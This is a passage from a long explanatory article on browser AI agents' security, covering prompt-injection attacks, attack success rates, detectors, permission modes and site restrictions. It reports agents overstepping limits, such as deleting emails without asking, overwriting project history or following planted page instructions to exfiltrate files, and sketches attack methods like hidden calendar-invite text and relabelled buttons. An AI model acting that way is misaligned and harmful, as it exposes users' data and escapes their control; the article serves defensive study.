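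Mozilla limited the length of titles. According to Insinuator, this makes the attack very unlikely but does not remove the underlying problem. ERNW published its findings in June 2026, after months of discussion with Mozilla. By then a bug had stopped summaries from working with Copilot, so ERNW could not repeat its original test.

Mozilla had also received a more general report about its summaries. In *are Firefox AI summaries vulnerable to prompt injection?*, freddy initially expected the impact to be minor, since a hostile page could mostly just change what the summary said. Another participant then got chatbots to open outside websites and save text in the user's personal memory. In Firefox 148, Mozilla began removing fake markers that a page could use to make its text look like a separate part of the prompt. One participant pointed out that removing them doesn't solve prompt injection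 and suggested creating summaries without the user's login, so a successful attack could do less.

The assistant in Firefox's newer Smart Window can read much more. According to Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window*, it can use open tabs and browsing history and search the web automatically. It can also group or close tabs, but it can't click buttons on a page, fill in forms or make purchases. Mozilla began offering Smart Window to users in the United States and Canada with Firefox 150.

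During development, gregtatum reported in *get_page_content tool should not be able to make arbitrary requests* that a page's title could make the assistant fetch an unrelated news article when the user had sent only a single character. Mozilla kept the ability to fetch new addresses but decided to control it with labels on the conversation.

In the source code from April 2026, one label marks a conversation as containing private data and the other marks it as containing untrusted content. When both are present, the assistant can't fetch a new address unless the user has mentioned it. Reading any page sets both labels, since the page may come from a logged-in session and its author may be hostile. The assistant can still read open tabs, because that makes no request. Mozilla also limits it to 15 open tabs and 15 history results at a time, so that a misled model can't collect everything at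 once.

This rule would have blocked the fragments attack, because after reading the attacker's page the assistant could not have fetched the first piece or sent anything to the fourth address. However, it also stops the assistant from following a useful link in an article unless the user opens or mentions it. After one page, the rule is stricter than Trail of Bits' proposal because it blocks even new addresses on the same site, but it makes an exception for addresses the user has supplied.

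Web searches were another exception. The code always allowed them because it assumed the search provider was trustworthy, but Trail of Bits had leaked data through Google without any wrongdoing by Google. One version of the search tool sent the user's latest message as the query, so the model couldn't add private text, but another let the model write the query. Mozilla now uses Exa as its search partner, so the channel Trail of Bits used may not exist in the current version.

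### False information in the chat memory

Blocking every outgoing request would not solve the problem of what an agent remembers. Most of the browsers in the University of Washington study saved chats to the user's account. On at least some attempts, Atlas, Gemini and Comet also used earlier chats to answer questions about a different page. Near the end of the tests, the researchers asked Comet for everything it knew about the animals Alice liked, and it listed seven it had collected from past conversations and pages.

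All of those pages belonged to the researchers. If one had come from an attacker and falsely claimed that Alice liked monkeys, the agent might have added monkeys to the list. The false claim would be enough without any instruction to the agent, so defences that look for text addressed to the model would miss it. Data can also cross origins without an attacker, which is why Wang and colleagues included harmless requests on clean pages in their benchmark, SOPBench.

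Roesner and Kohlbrenner give a more serious example. A user visits a page that imitates their bank and lists a false phone number. The agent may recognize the page as fraudulent. Weeks later, the user asks for the bank's number, and the agent finds the false one in its memory without the details that made the page suspicious. The user then calls the attacker. The researchers did not test this scenario, but they saw Atlas confuse which information came from which tab.

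Memory can also preserve an instruction that failed at first. An agent might ignore an instruction on a Reddit page to post the user's bank number on its next visit. Roesner suspects that agents mix information from different origins when they revise and compress their memories, so the instruction could later appear without any sign that it came from Reddit. The model might then treat it as something the user wanted.

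Any of this can happen even if the agent never clicks, types or requests an address. Atlas without Agent Mode could not read frames and needed permission to type, but it still shared chat history across tabs. Recording where each remembered statement came from would help, because the agent could then check whether the bank's number had come from the bank. Ordinary software outside the model would have to keep this record, since a model that summarizes its own memories can lose the source along with other details.

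## How often do agents still obey instructions planted in a page?

The attacks on Comet and Atlas worked because a model followed text that an attacker had written. If models reliably ignored such text, a browser could give its agent broad access at much less risk. Researchers measure this vulnerability by the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which an attack made the agent do what the attacker wanted.

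Published rates vary widely, even for the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes results for another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Perplexity with Purdue and Rutgers universities, also tested Sonnet 5.

| Test of Sonnet 5 | Attack | Tries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser, with safeguards | Fixed | 10 per scenario | 0% of tries |
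| Anthropic, browser, without safeguards | Fixed | 10 per scenario | 0.28% of tries, 2 of 110 scenarios |
| Chen and colleagues, original text | Fixed, from live web pages | 1 per task | 2.05% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, revised text | Rewritten after each failure | Up to 64 per task | 30.66% of tasks |
| Anthropic, coding, without safeguards | Attacker trained on the test scenarios | 200 per scenario | 19.47% of tries, 36 of 40 scenarios |

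### What the percentage counts

How often agents obey planted instructions depends most on the type of attacker. In a fixed attack, researchers prepare a text in advance and use it unchanged. An adaptive attacker rewrites the text based on the agent's responses until it works. Chen and colleagues gave each agent 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, starting each task with a planted instruction from their collection. If the agent ignored the instruction, one model analyzed why and another wrote a new version.

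| Agent | Original text | After rewriting | Rewritten, to change something in an application | Rewritten, to change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

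GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 looked about equally safe against the original text, but most of the difference between them appears in the other columns. In the last two columns, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted attacks meant to trigger an action much better than attacks meant only to change an answer. An agent that can only read is exposed mainly to attacks on its answers, which succeeded more often than attacks meant to trigger an action against every model in the table.

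A model that resists one attacker can also fail against a stronger one on the same scenarios. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios, and 2.68% of its tries succeeded against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a version for longer and on more varied attacks, and 90.93% of its tries succeeded against the same model. Anthropic calls the second test highly permissive because the attacker had practised on the scenarios used in the test.

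The success rate also depends on the number of tries. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, but after 200 tries the rate was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the 200-try rate only to 57.1%.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. In their adaptive test, Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent met the attacker's whole goal. In a separate test, they used another model, GPT-5.4, to check whether the agent's answer or tool calls had followed the planted instruction. By that looser standard, Sonnet 5 followed the instruction on at least 19.74% of pages, although the original texts met their whole goal in only 2.05% of tasks. The two tests used different samples and setups, so the definition of success probably explains only part of the gap.

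Finally, a rate may describe a model alone or a whole product. Anthropic's products use probes that scan what a tool returns, such as the text of a page, and warn the model about likely attacks. Auto mode uses these probes and also separately checks Claude's actions against the user's request.

Even the results without these safeguards don't always come from one model. When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content is triggered, Fable 5.1 passes the request to an older Claude model. In Anthropic's browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through such handovers.

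### Anthropic's browser tests since 2025

When Anthropic began its Chrome pilot in August 2025, it tested 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them (Anthropic, *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, 2025). In one successful attack, an email posing as the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking the user. On a small set of four browser-specific attack types, such as invisible form fields, the safeguards reduced the rate from 35.7% to 0%. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate".

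By November 2025, the extension had a new model, Opus 4.5, and new safeguards. Anthropic tested it with an adaptive attacker that combined techniques already known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% attack success rate, which it describes as a meaningful risk. Anthropic's current safety advice for users gives a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8 against known techniques. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

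Anthropic then retired its original test, because no attack succeeded any more and the test couldn't show further progress. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results from a replacement that uses attacks from professional testers. Opus 4.5, running with the best safeguards of November 2025, failed 16.7% of the time. This was higher than the earlier 1% because the new attacks were stronger and Anthropic had changed other conditions, including how much the model reasons before acting and which attempts it counts, not because the product had become worse. The new rate excludes attempts in which the agent never opened the page or email containing the attack.

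The September 2026 system card reports on 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then used them on newer models, so the attacks were not adapted to the models in the table.

| Model | Without safeguards | Scenarios with a success | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
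| Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |

Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed in November.

The true rate can be above zero even when the measured rate is zero. If an event never happens in n independent tries, the upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. For 1,100 tries, that is about 0.3%. But tries at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count the 110 scenarios, which gives a limit of about 2.7%. Both limits apply only to attacks like those tested.

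Anthropic's comparison with other developers uses a Gray Swan benchmark that covers coding, tool use and computer use but has no separate browser category. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. For most of the others, the rate was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published the comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Sonnet 5's lead in the Perplexity study is consistent with these results.

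### Detectors that read the page first

One defence is to train the agent's own model to resist planted instructions. Anthropic keeps a library of attacks from automated attackers, human testers and real use, and adds each new successful attack to the training material. Another is a detector, a separate and usually smaller model that checks the page for planted instructions.

Perplexity's first BrowseSafe collection had 14,719 pages for training and testing such detectors. BrowseSafe++ expands this to 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one contains an attack. Without such pairs, a detector might learn that attacks usually appear on forums, for example, and flag forums. Training on pairs also teaches the detector to score the attacked page higher than its clean copy by a set margin.

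The resulting detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, has only 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run. Chen and colleagues compared it with general models given the same job, the leading ones of which cost $19 to $181. The table covers HTML pages. The share of attacks caught is calculated from the published accuracy, which is possible because the test had equal numbers of attacked and clean pages.

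| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | about 98% | 1.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 97% | 14.32% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 98% | 20.99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.03% |

False alarms are a bigger problem than it appears from these figures, because most pages are harmless. If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, then out of 100,000 pages BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 98 of the 100 with attacks and wrongly flag about 1,350 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 15 would be real. If the browser stopped the agent at each alarm, users would soon want to turn the detector off. The detector flagged 7.40% of clean pages when they were converted to Markdown.

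BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages. The original BrowseSafe detector did much worse on other researchers' data. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the detector caught 94.77% of attacks in one outside collection, 19.40% in *WARD*'s own collection and none in a collection of visual attacks. The detector reads only text, so it could not detect instructions that appeared only in a screenshot.

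WARD, a detector built by Cao and colleagues, reads both a page's HTML and a screenshot. The team trained it on about 177,000 examples from popular websites and from imitations of services such as email and social media. Some of the attacks also targeted the detector, for example by telling it to ignore suspicious content. To test this part of the training, the team added fake verdicts that the page was harmless, which were not in the training data. An earlier version without this training caught as few as 17% of these attacks in one test, while the finished version caught all of them.

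The team then ran an automated attacker against WARD and trained WARD on the attacks that succeeded, repeating this several times. In the final test on new sites, the attacker got past WARD in at most 5.62% of examples, with ten tries at each. When tested with another group's adaptive attack method on tasks such as summarizing documents, WARD let through an average of about 3% of attacks, while two older defences let through 92%. WARD flagged about 0.26% of harmless steps in ordinary web tasks and ran alongside the agent without slowing it down.

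These are strong results, though the group that built the detector also ran the tests. An attack that gets past WARD still has to get the agent to obey it, so the product's failure rate could be lower than 5.62%. An attacker with more than ten tries could raise that rate.

Models that follow a planted instruction can often recognize the attack when asked separately. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once while doing a task. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it had flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it. A browser therefore gains something by checking the page in a separate step and acting on the answer, rather than relying on the model to detect attacks while it works.

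### Planted instructions on live websites

Most tests use attacks that researchers invented, but Chen and colleagues built BrowseSafe++ from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier and a list of suspicious phrases picked out about 1.15 million candidates. After removing duplicates, the team had three leading models vote twice on each page and kept the pages with at least four of the six votes. This left 58,036 pages, or 5.3%. Privacy and quality checks reduced the number to 32,187.

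The team left the planted text unchanged and rewrote the rest of each page to remove personal details. Common approaches included fake policy updates, fake verification requests and attempts to override the user's preferences. In about a quarter of the full collection, the instruction was in a different language from the page, most often English on a page in another language. Whoever wrote such an instruction may have been writing for models rather than for the site's readers.

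So planted instructions do appear on the web, but the 5.3% is a share of candidates that filters had already selected as suspicious, not of all web pages. The count also doesn't show how many people lost data or money. The definition covers any instruction that tries to redirect an agent from its task, which could include pranks and security researchers' experiments. The collection probably also underrepresents subtle attacks, because it includes only pages that software and then several models flagged as suspicious.

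The original texts succeeded in only 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. This suggests that much of the planted text agents encounter today is crude compared with what an attacker could produce by revising it.

### One percent, over many pages

Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of hostile pages. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one success in n hostile pages is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 50% at 69 pages.

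Independence between attempts is often a poor assumption, because an attacker can put the same text on every page. Suppose nine texts in ten never work on a given agent and the tenth works 10% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but an agent that keeps meeting one text drawn at random has a 90% chance of facing no risk and a 10% chance of facing a 10% risk at each encounter. In the most extreme case with the same average, one text in 100 always works and the others never do.

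| Hostile pages | Independent chances | Same text, one in ten works sometimes | Same text, one in 100 always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% | 1% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 10.0% | 1% |

Anthropic's browser results look more like the dependent cases. If the 29 successful attacks against Fable 5.1 had been independent, they would have been spread across about 26 of the 110 scenarios. They all occurred in just 10, where nearly three in ten attempts succeeded.

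This is reassuring only if the attacker picks a text at random. An attacker can instead install the same browser, try many texts on their own account and publish one that works. In the middle case, the victim's risk is then 10% on the first page and reaches 65% after ten pages. Dependence also doesn't reduce the expected number of victims. If a million users each meet one hostile page, a 1% rate means 10,000 successful attacks on average, whether these are scattered or all come from one text that works on everybody.

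### Is a lower rate worth having?

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. *Building Browser Agents* argues that detectors make attacks less likely to succeed but don't eliminate any type of attack. It considers even a very small failure rate unacceptable when an agent has access to email, banking or a company's internal software.

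Lower rates still help. Against the same million users, cutting the rate from 11.2% to 0.1% would reduce successful attacks from 112,000 to about 1,000. Attackers who only copy old texts would mostly fail, and the others would have to spend time and money on testing. Anthropic also argues that real attackers usually know less about their target than its test attackers do, and that repeated attempts make real attackers easier to detect.

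That last argument is weaker for a browser anyone can download, since an attacker can do much of the testing in private. The vendor might still notice suspicious activity on the attacker's account, because the model usually runs on the vendor's servers. But researchers at Brave, Trail of Bits and the University of Washington all developed working attacks on products they could run themselves, and a criminal could do the same.

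A browser maker can therefore count on a well-trained model and a detector to stop most crude attacks. But a 0% attack success rate in testing doesn't justify giving the agent unrestricted access, because one successful attack can be enough to take over an account, as Brave showed with Comet.

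## How are an agent's powers divided into permission levels?

Since some planted instructions will get past the model, developers also limit what an agent can do without approval. A permission has four parts: an action, the site where the agent can take it, how long the approval lasts, and who gives it. Permissions range from a single click on one shop's site to any action on any site until further notice. The user often gives approval, but a company's administrator, the AI vendor or a second model can also give it.

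### Permission types in Claude in Chrome

sshh12 found eight permission types in version 1.0.56 of Claude in Chrome. Separate types covered navigating, reading a page, clicking, typing and uploading an image. Another applied when a tab moved from one domain to another. ("Domain" here means a site's name, such as example.com, not a group of CDP commands.) The last two covered approving a plan and using tools on remote servers.

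The user could approve a request for a single tool call, or give a lasting approval that applied to the domain until they revoked it.

The extension's permissions also depended on the site's category, which it looked up on Anthropic's servers before opening an address and cached for five minutes. One category had no restrictions. The extension blocked sites in two others and showed a notice in place of the page. For a fourth, it always asked the user and didn't offer lasting approval. A company could also block sites for its employees.

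sshh12 did not identify the sites in each category. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude cannot access adult sites or known piracy sites, and it asks before accessing financial ones. Financial sites may therefore belong to the always-ask category. Because the categories come from a server, Anthropic can reclassify a site without updating the extension.

### Comparing two shops

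Suppose a user asks Claude to compare the price of a kettle in two shops and add it to the basket at the cheaper shop. The table shows the permission type that each step would have needed in version 1.0.56 if the second shop were cheaper.

| Step | Permission type | Site |
|---|---|---|
| Open the first shop's page for the kettle | Navigate | First shop |
| Take a screenshot to see the price | Read | First shop |
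| Open the second shop in the same tab | Navigate, change domain | Second shop |
| Scroll down to the kettle | Read | Second shop |
| Take a screenshot to see the price | Read | Second shop |
| Hover over a menu to see the colours | Click | Second shop |
| Type the quantity | Type | Second shop |
| Click "Add to basket" | Click | Second shop |

A user who approved every step would see at least eight prompts for this short task. If the user could give each shop lasting approval, there would be about two prompts, and if the user approved a plan that listed both shops, there would be one.

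Fewer prompts also give the user less control. Anthropic describes lasting approval as permission for Claude to take multiple actions on a site, so a user who grants it to let Claude read prices also lets Claude click. The permission type alone cannot allow a click on "Add to basket" and block one on "Buy now", so another mechanism has to identify what each button does.

The extension checks that the tab is still on the same domain, which keeps an approval from carrying over to another site. But the approved site could move a different button under the pointer after Claude took its screenshot, and the check would still pass because the domain would be the same. A click on a payment form embedded from another origin would also pass, because the check uses only the tab's address.

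### Is scrolling a kind of reading?

The extension used the same CDP command to scroll, hover and click. Scrolling counted as reading and hovering counted as clicking, although neither pressed a button.

One reason to treat hovering more strictly is that it can open a menu or run code attached to a button. But scrolling can also run a page's code, for example to load more posts in a feed. A strict definition of reading, as something that has no effect on the page, would exclude both.

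All key presses counted as typing, so pressing Page Down needed permission to type, while scrolling the same distance with the mouse wheel needed only permission to read. Pressing Enter in a form can also submit it, so a user who allowed typing but refused clicks might wrongly expect to control when the form was sent.

sshh12 lists no permission type for javascript_tool, the tool that runs code written by the model. Such code can read a page, press its buttons and fill in its forms all at once, so it doesn't fit any of the types.

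The types therefore describe the agent's action, such as a click, rather than its effect. Software can classify the action reliably because the tool call specifies it. The user usually cares about the effect, such as whether a message gets sent, which depends on the page.

### Manual, Auto and Skip

Version 1.0.56 had three internal permission modes: "ask", "follow_a_plan" and "skip_all_permission_checks". Anthropic has since changed both the names and the choices.

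| Current mode | Former name shown to users | Nearest mode in version 1.0.56 | Who approves an ordinary action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manually approve (Manual) | Ask before acting | ask or follow_a_plan | The user |
| Automatically approve (Auto) | None | None | An automatic check, which may refer the action to the user |
| Skip all approvals (Skip) | Act without asking | skip_all_permission_checks | Nobody |

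Manual mode works differently in the two side panels. In the classic one, Claude first presents a plan listing the sites it wants to use and the steps it will take. After the user approves the plan, Claude works independently within it. In the newer Cowork panel, Claude asks before each action instead of presenting a plan. The user can then allow that action, allow everything on the site, or refuse.

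When the check blocks an action in Auto, the default in the Cowork panel, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the blocks continue, Claude goes back to asking about every step.

Anthropic's current guide also lists exceptions for riskier actions.

| Rule | Actions |
|---|---|
| Claude asks even on a site with lasting approval | Downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information, granting authorizations |
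| Claude asks in every mode | Changing permission settings, granting authorizations, entering potentially sensitive information, permanently deleting things |
| Claude must not do it at all | Making purchases or other financial transactions, creating accounts, handling sensitive card or ID data, downloading from untrusted sources, giving investment advice, trading, changing system files, completing instructions from emails or web content |

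In the kettle example, Claude could fill the basket but not pay.

Anthropic can change these levels at any time. An older copy of the guide prohibited permanent deletion, but Claude can now delete emails and files if the user agrees. Anthropic's pages also disagree about entering sensitive data, which the safety page lists as prohibited but the guide allows with permission.

It is also unclear what enforces the exceptions. According to the guide, nothing checks Claude's actions automatically in Skip mode, yet Claude still needs explicit permission for the actions in the second row. Either separate code catches those actions, or Anthropic relies on the model to stop and ask. Code can easily detect a download, but it can't reliably detect investment advice or determine whether an instruction came from a web page. An indirect prompt injection attack succeeds when the model follows instructions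 planted in web content, so the ban on completing such instructions only works when the model resists the attack.

### Rules inside a privileged program

The permission manager that enforces these levels is part of the same program that sends the clicks. Chrome does not check the levels. When the user installs the extension, Chrome gives it debugger access, and will then carry out its clicks on ordinary pages whether or not the user approved them.

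The extension's permission checks help against a misled model because the model has to wait while the extension checks each request. They help much less if the extension has a flaw or accepts commands from the wrong sender. After Anthropic's patch in May 2026, LayerX found that a malicious extension could open a side panel that skipped the approval requests, even if the user had chosen to receive them.

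A working approval prompt can limit the damage from a flaw elsewhere in the extension. In 2026, the security firm Manifold found that another extension could fake a click on claude.ai to start one of nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in the default mode at the time, the user had to click an approval box before Claude could read anything. According to TechRadar, the flaw's severity score was 7.7 out of 10 with approvals on and 9.6 when Claude could act without them.

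Auto may protect less against this sort of attack, because during the automatic check a faked click makes the attacker's task look like something the user requested.

### The addresses Comet refuses to open

Comet has fixed limits in its comet-agent extension, which checks the address before it carries out a command from Perplexity's servers. Zenity Labs calls these hard boundaries because the model can't override them.

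Three separate checks cover the browser's internal pages (including its settings and password manager), addresses that open files on the user's computer, and certain document types. Comet also refuses addresses on a list that Perplexity defines. Users can add domains in the Assistant settings, and Comet won't act on those sites.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that predates the file check and began with a calendar invitation. The invitation appeared to be for an ordinary job interview, but it contained instructions for the agent below a long run of blank lines. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the instructions sent the agent to the attacker's website, where a button led to the files on the user's computer.

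The website presented the search as a treasure hunt. The agent went through folders, opened a file of dummy passwords that Zenity had placed there, and put the contents into an address on the attacker's server. Comet warned the user after it had sent the data in one version of the attack, and gave no warning in another version that ran in the background.

Comet's own extensions evidently had access to local files. A user could reasonably want the agent to have this access, for example to find a document. Before the fix, Comet relied on the model to judge whether the user had asked it to open local files.

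Zenity reported the problem on October 22, 2025, and Perplexity classified it as critical. On January 23, 2026, Perplexity issued a fix that stopped the agent from opening file addresses. Four days later, Zenity found that the agent could still reach the files if the address began with a prefix that makes the browser show a page's source code. Perplexity issued a second fix on February 11, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked. Zenity's undated description of Comet includes code that blocks both forms of address, so that code probably dates from after the second fix.

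### A block in code and a refusal by the model

The main weakness of a block in code is that it stops only what the programmer thought of. The January fix failed because the programmer had missed another way to write the same address. But once Perplexity added the missing form, no wording in an invitation could get the agent past the check.

A model may recognize and refuse a dangerous request in a form that nobody listed, but rewording the request can change its decision. Zenity wrote some instructions in Hebrew because this made it easier to get past Comet's defences, and it refined the invitation through repeated tests on its own accounts. Perplexity also made Comet's model stricter about asking for confirmation. Zenity considers this a useful but softer defence, since it still depends on the model.

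Models can also fail to apply what they know. *SEAM* (2026) found that agents refused a harmful task when someone described the harm, but often carried it out when the harm was apparent only from the screen. In one set of tests with a DeepSeek model, the agent always loaded the page containing the fact that revealed the harm before it had to choose. It still confirmed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. When the fact was in an email that the agent didn't need to open for the task, it rarely opened the email, and the share of runs ending in the harmful action rose above 90%.

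Hard-coded blocks suit places an agent never needs to go, such as the password manager. They are less useful for Gmail, because an agent that answers the user's mail has to open the same site an attacker would target. Blocking by site address can't stop unwanted replies without also stopping wanted ones. Blocks also prevent some legitimate requests. Comet users, for example, can open their local files themselves but can't ask the agent to do it.

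Comet's checks have the same limitation as Claude's permission manager, because they run inside the extension that controls the pages. They restrict a misled model, but an attacker who could change the extension's code could remove them.

### Do people read approval prompts?

When code can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, the agent usually asks the user to approve the action. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from programming agents, which ask before running commands. Users may respond somewhat differently to browser prompts.

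According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. However, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous permission request. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and at some point replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

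The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making automatic approval the default. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were just as low at the beginning.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, an action went ahead under automatic approval, usually because the user had turned off the prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. These figures don't measure how often prompts prevent harm, because people seldom report harm that was avoided.

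*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, gives vendors a reason to be careful about using a user's past approvals to decide when the agent can stop asking about similar actions. People may keep approving because they are tired or have a deadline. Software that treated these approvals as a sign of trust would give the agent more power when its user is paying least attention.

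A browser prompt that asks only for permission to click can be just as uninformative. A step that is harmless on its own may also complete a harmful sequence, as when an agent that has read a private email asks to open a new page. One prompt design in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence.

### Approving a plan

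With a plan, the user makes one decision at the start, while they are still thinking about the task. People seem to take this decision more seriously, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections surely have nothing to do with safety. A user might just want the work done another way, but even then they must have read the plan.

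The plan also has to restrict the agent. When Zenity Labs tested a beta version of Claude in Chrome, the user asked for a summary of a page and approved a simple plan. Claude then also went to Wikipedia. The visit was harmless and no attacker was involved, but it wasn't in the plan.

According to Anthropic's current guide, Claude will ask before using a site outside the plan. Software can enforce this rule, because a plan in version 1.0.56 listed domains that the extension could compare with each address. The plan also briefly described the steps, usually in three to seven items. Ordinary code can't check a click against a phrase like "compare the prices", so keeping to the steps depends on a model's judgment.

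### What automatic review catches and misses

Auto mode gives that judgment to a second model. Claude in Chrome uses the same mechanism as Claude Code, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works. In Claude Code, some safe actions, such as reading files, go ahead without review. A fast filter checks whether any other action might be dangerous, and tends towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning about it before making the final decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

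In the version Anthropic described, the reviewing model received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they couldn't influence the reviewer to approve something. It also removed the content of files and web pages, so that text planted there couldn't reach the reviewer directly. Anthropic's probes scanned that content separately.

Automatic review is meant to catch the agent's own mistakes as well as attacks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites with no attacker involved. Anthropic tested the review on 10,000 ordinary tool calls, 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

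| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Real excessive actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system much less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A browser user could easily be just as vague, for example by asking an agent to tidy their inbox when they may not want it to delete anything.

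Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the system with invented cases, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who work on riskier projects may prefer to approve actions themselves, so auto mode may not account for the whole difference.

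Outsiders have found ways around Claude Code's auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, August 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported that it worked 80% of the time.

Clicks in a browser are harder to review than commands typed into a computer, because a command usually contains enough information to judge it, while a click is only a pair of coordinates. The reviewer needs to know what is at that position, and according to Anthropic, the browser version of the reviewer can see the latest screenshot. However, this lets the author of a hostile page control what the reviewer sees. LayerX misled the agent itself by changing the label of a "Share" button to "Request feedback", after which Claude clicked it and shared a private file. A reviewer that relied on the same screenshot could make the same mistake.

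Anthropic advises users to watch Claude closely or switch to Manual when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. This is reasonable for a short task, but the study of testers suggests that over a long one Manual could protect the user less than Auto, because hardly anyone is still checking by the fiftieth prompt. A browser could combine the two by reviewing routine browsing automatically and asking the user only about the few steps that are hard to undo.

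## How does Chrome limit the sites its agent may read and act on?

Claude in Chrome and Comet enforce their limits inside the extensions that control the pages. Google makes the whole browser, so it can build the limits on its own agent into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), a post by a member of Chrome's security team, describes how. It appeared in December 2025, a few weeks before Google launched the agent under the name auto browse.

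The agent's main model, the planner, is a version of Gemini that reads pages and proposes each action. Google trains Gemini on known attacks and uses spotlighting, a technique that steers the model to follow the user instead of the page. Parker still considers the planner "inherently vulnerable" to planted instructions, so the rest of the design limits what it can do after a page has misled it.

### Two lists of sites

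Chrome limits its agent's access to sites through what Google calls Agent Origin Sets. For each task, Chrome keeps a list of read-only origins, whose content the agent may read, and a list of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. The agent should have no access to any other origin unless the user has shared a page from it.

Chrome can withhold content from the model. If a page contains a frame from an origin on neither list, the user sees the frame but the planner receives the page without it.

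The lists also limit where data can go, because the planner can take data from any origin on either list but write only to the read-writable ones. The lists don't record which page a piece of text came from, so text from one permitted site can still end up on another. The origin labels proposed by Wang and colleagues address this gap.

A read-only site can still receive data through the URLs that the agent requests, so Chrome has a fixed rule that the model may write only known, public URLs. An attacker might get past this rule, as with OpenAI's index check, by making the agent request a series of public pages that together spell out a secret. The attacker would also need a site on one of the lists to receive those requests.

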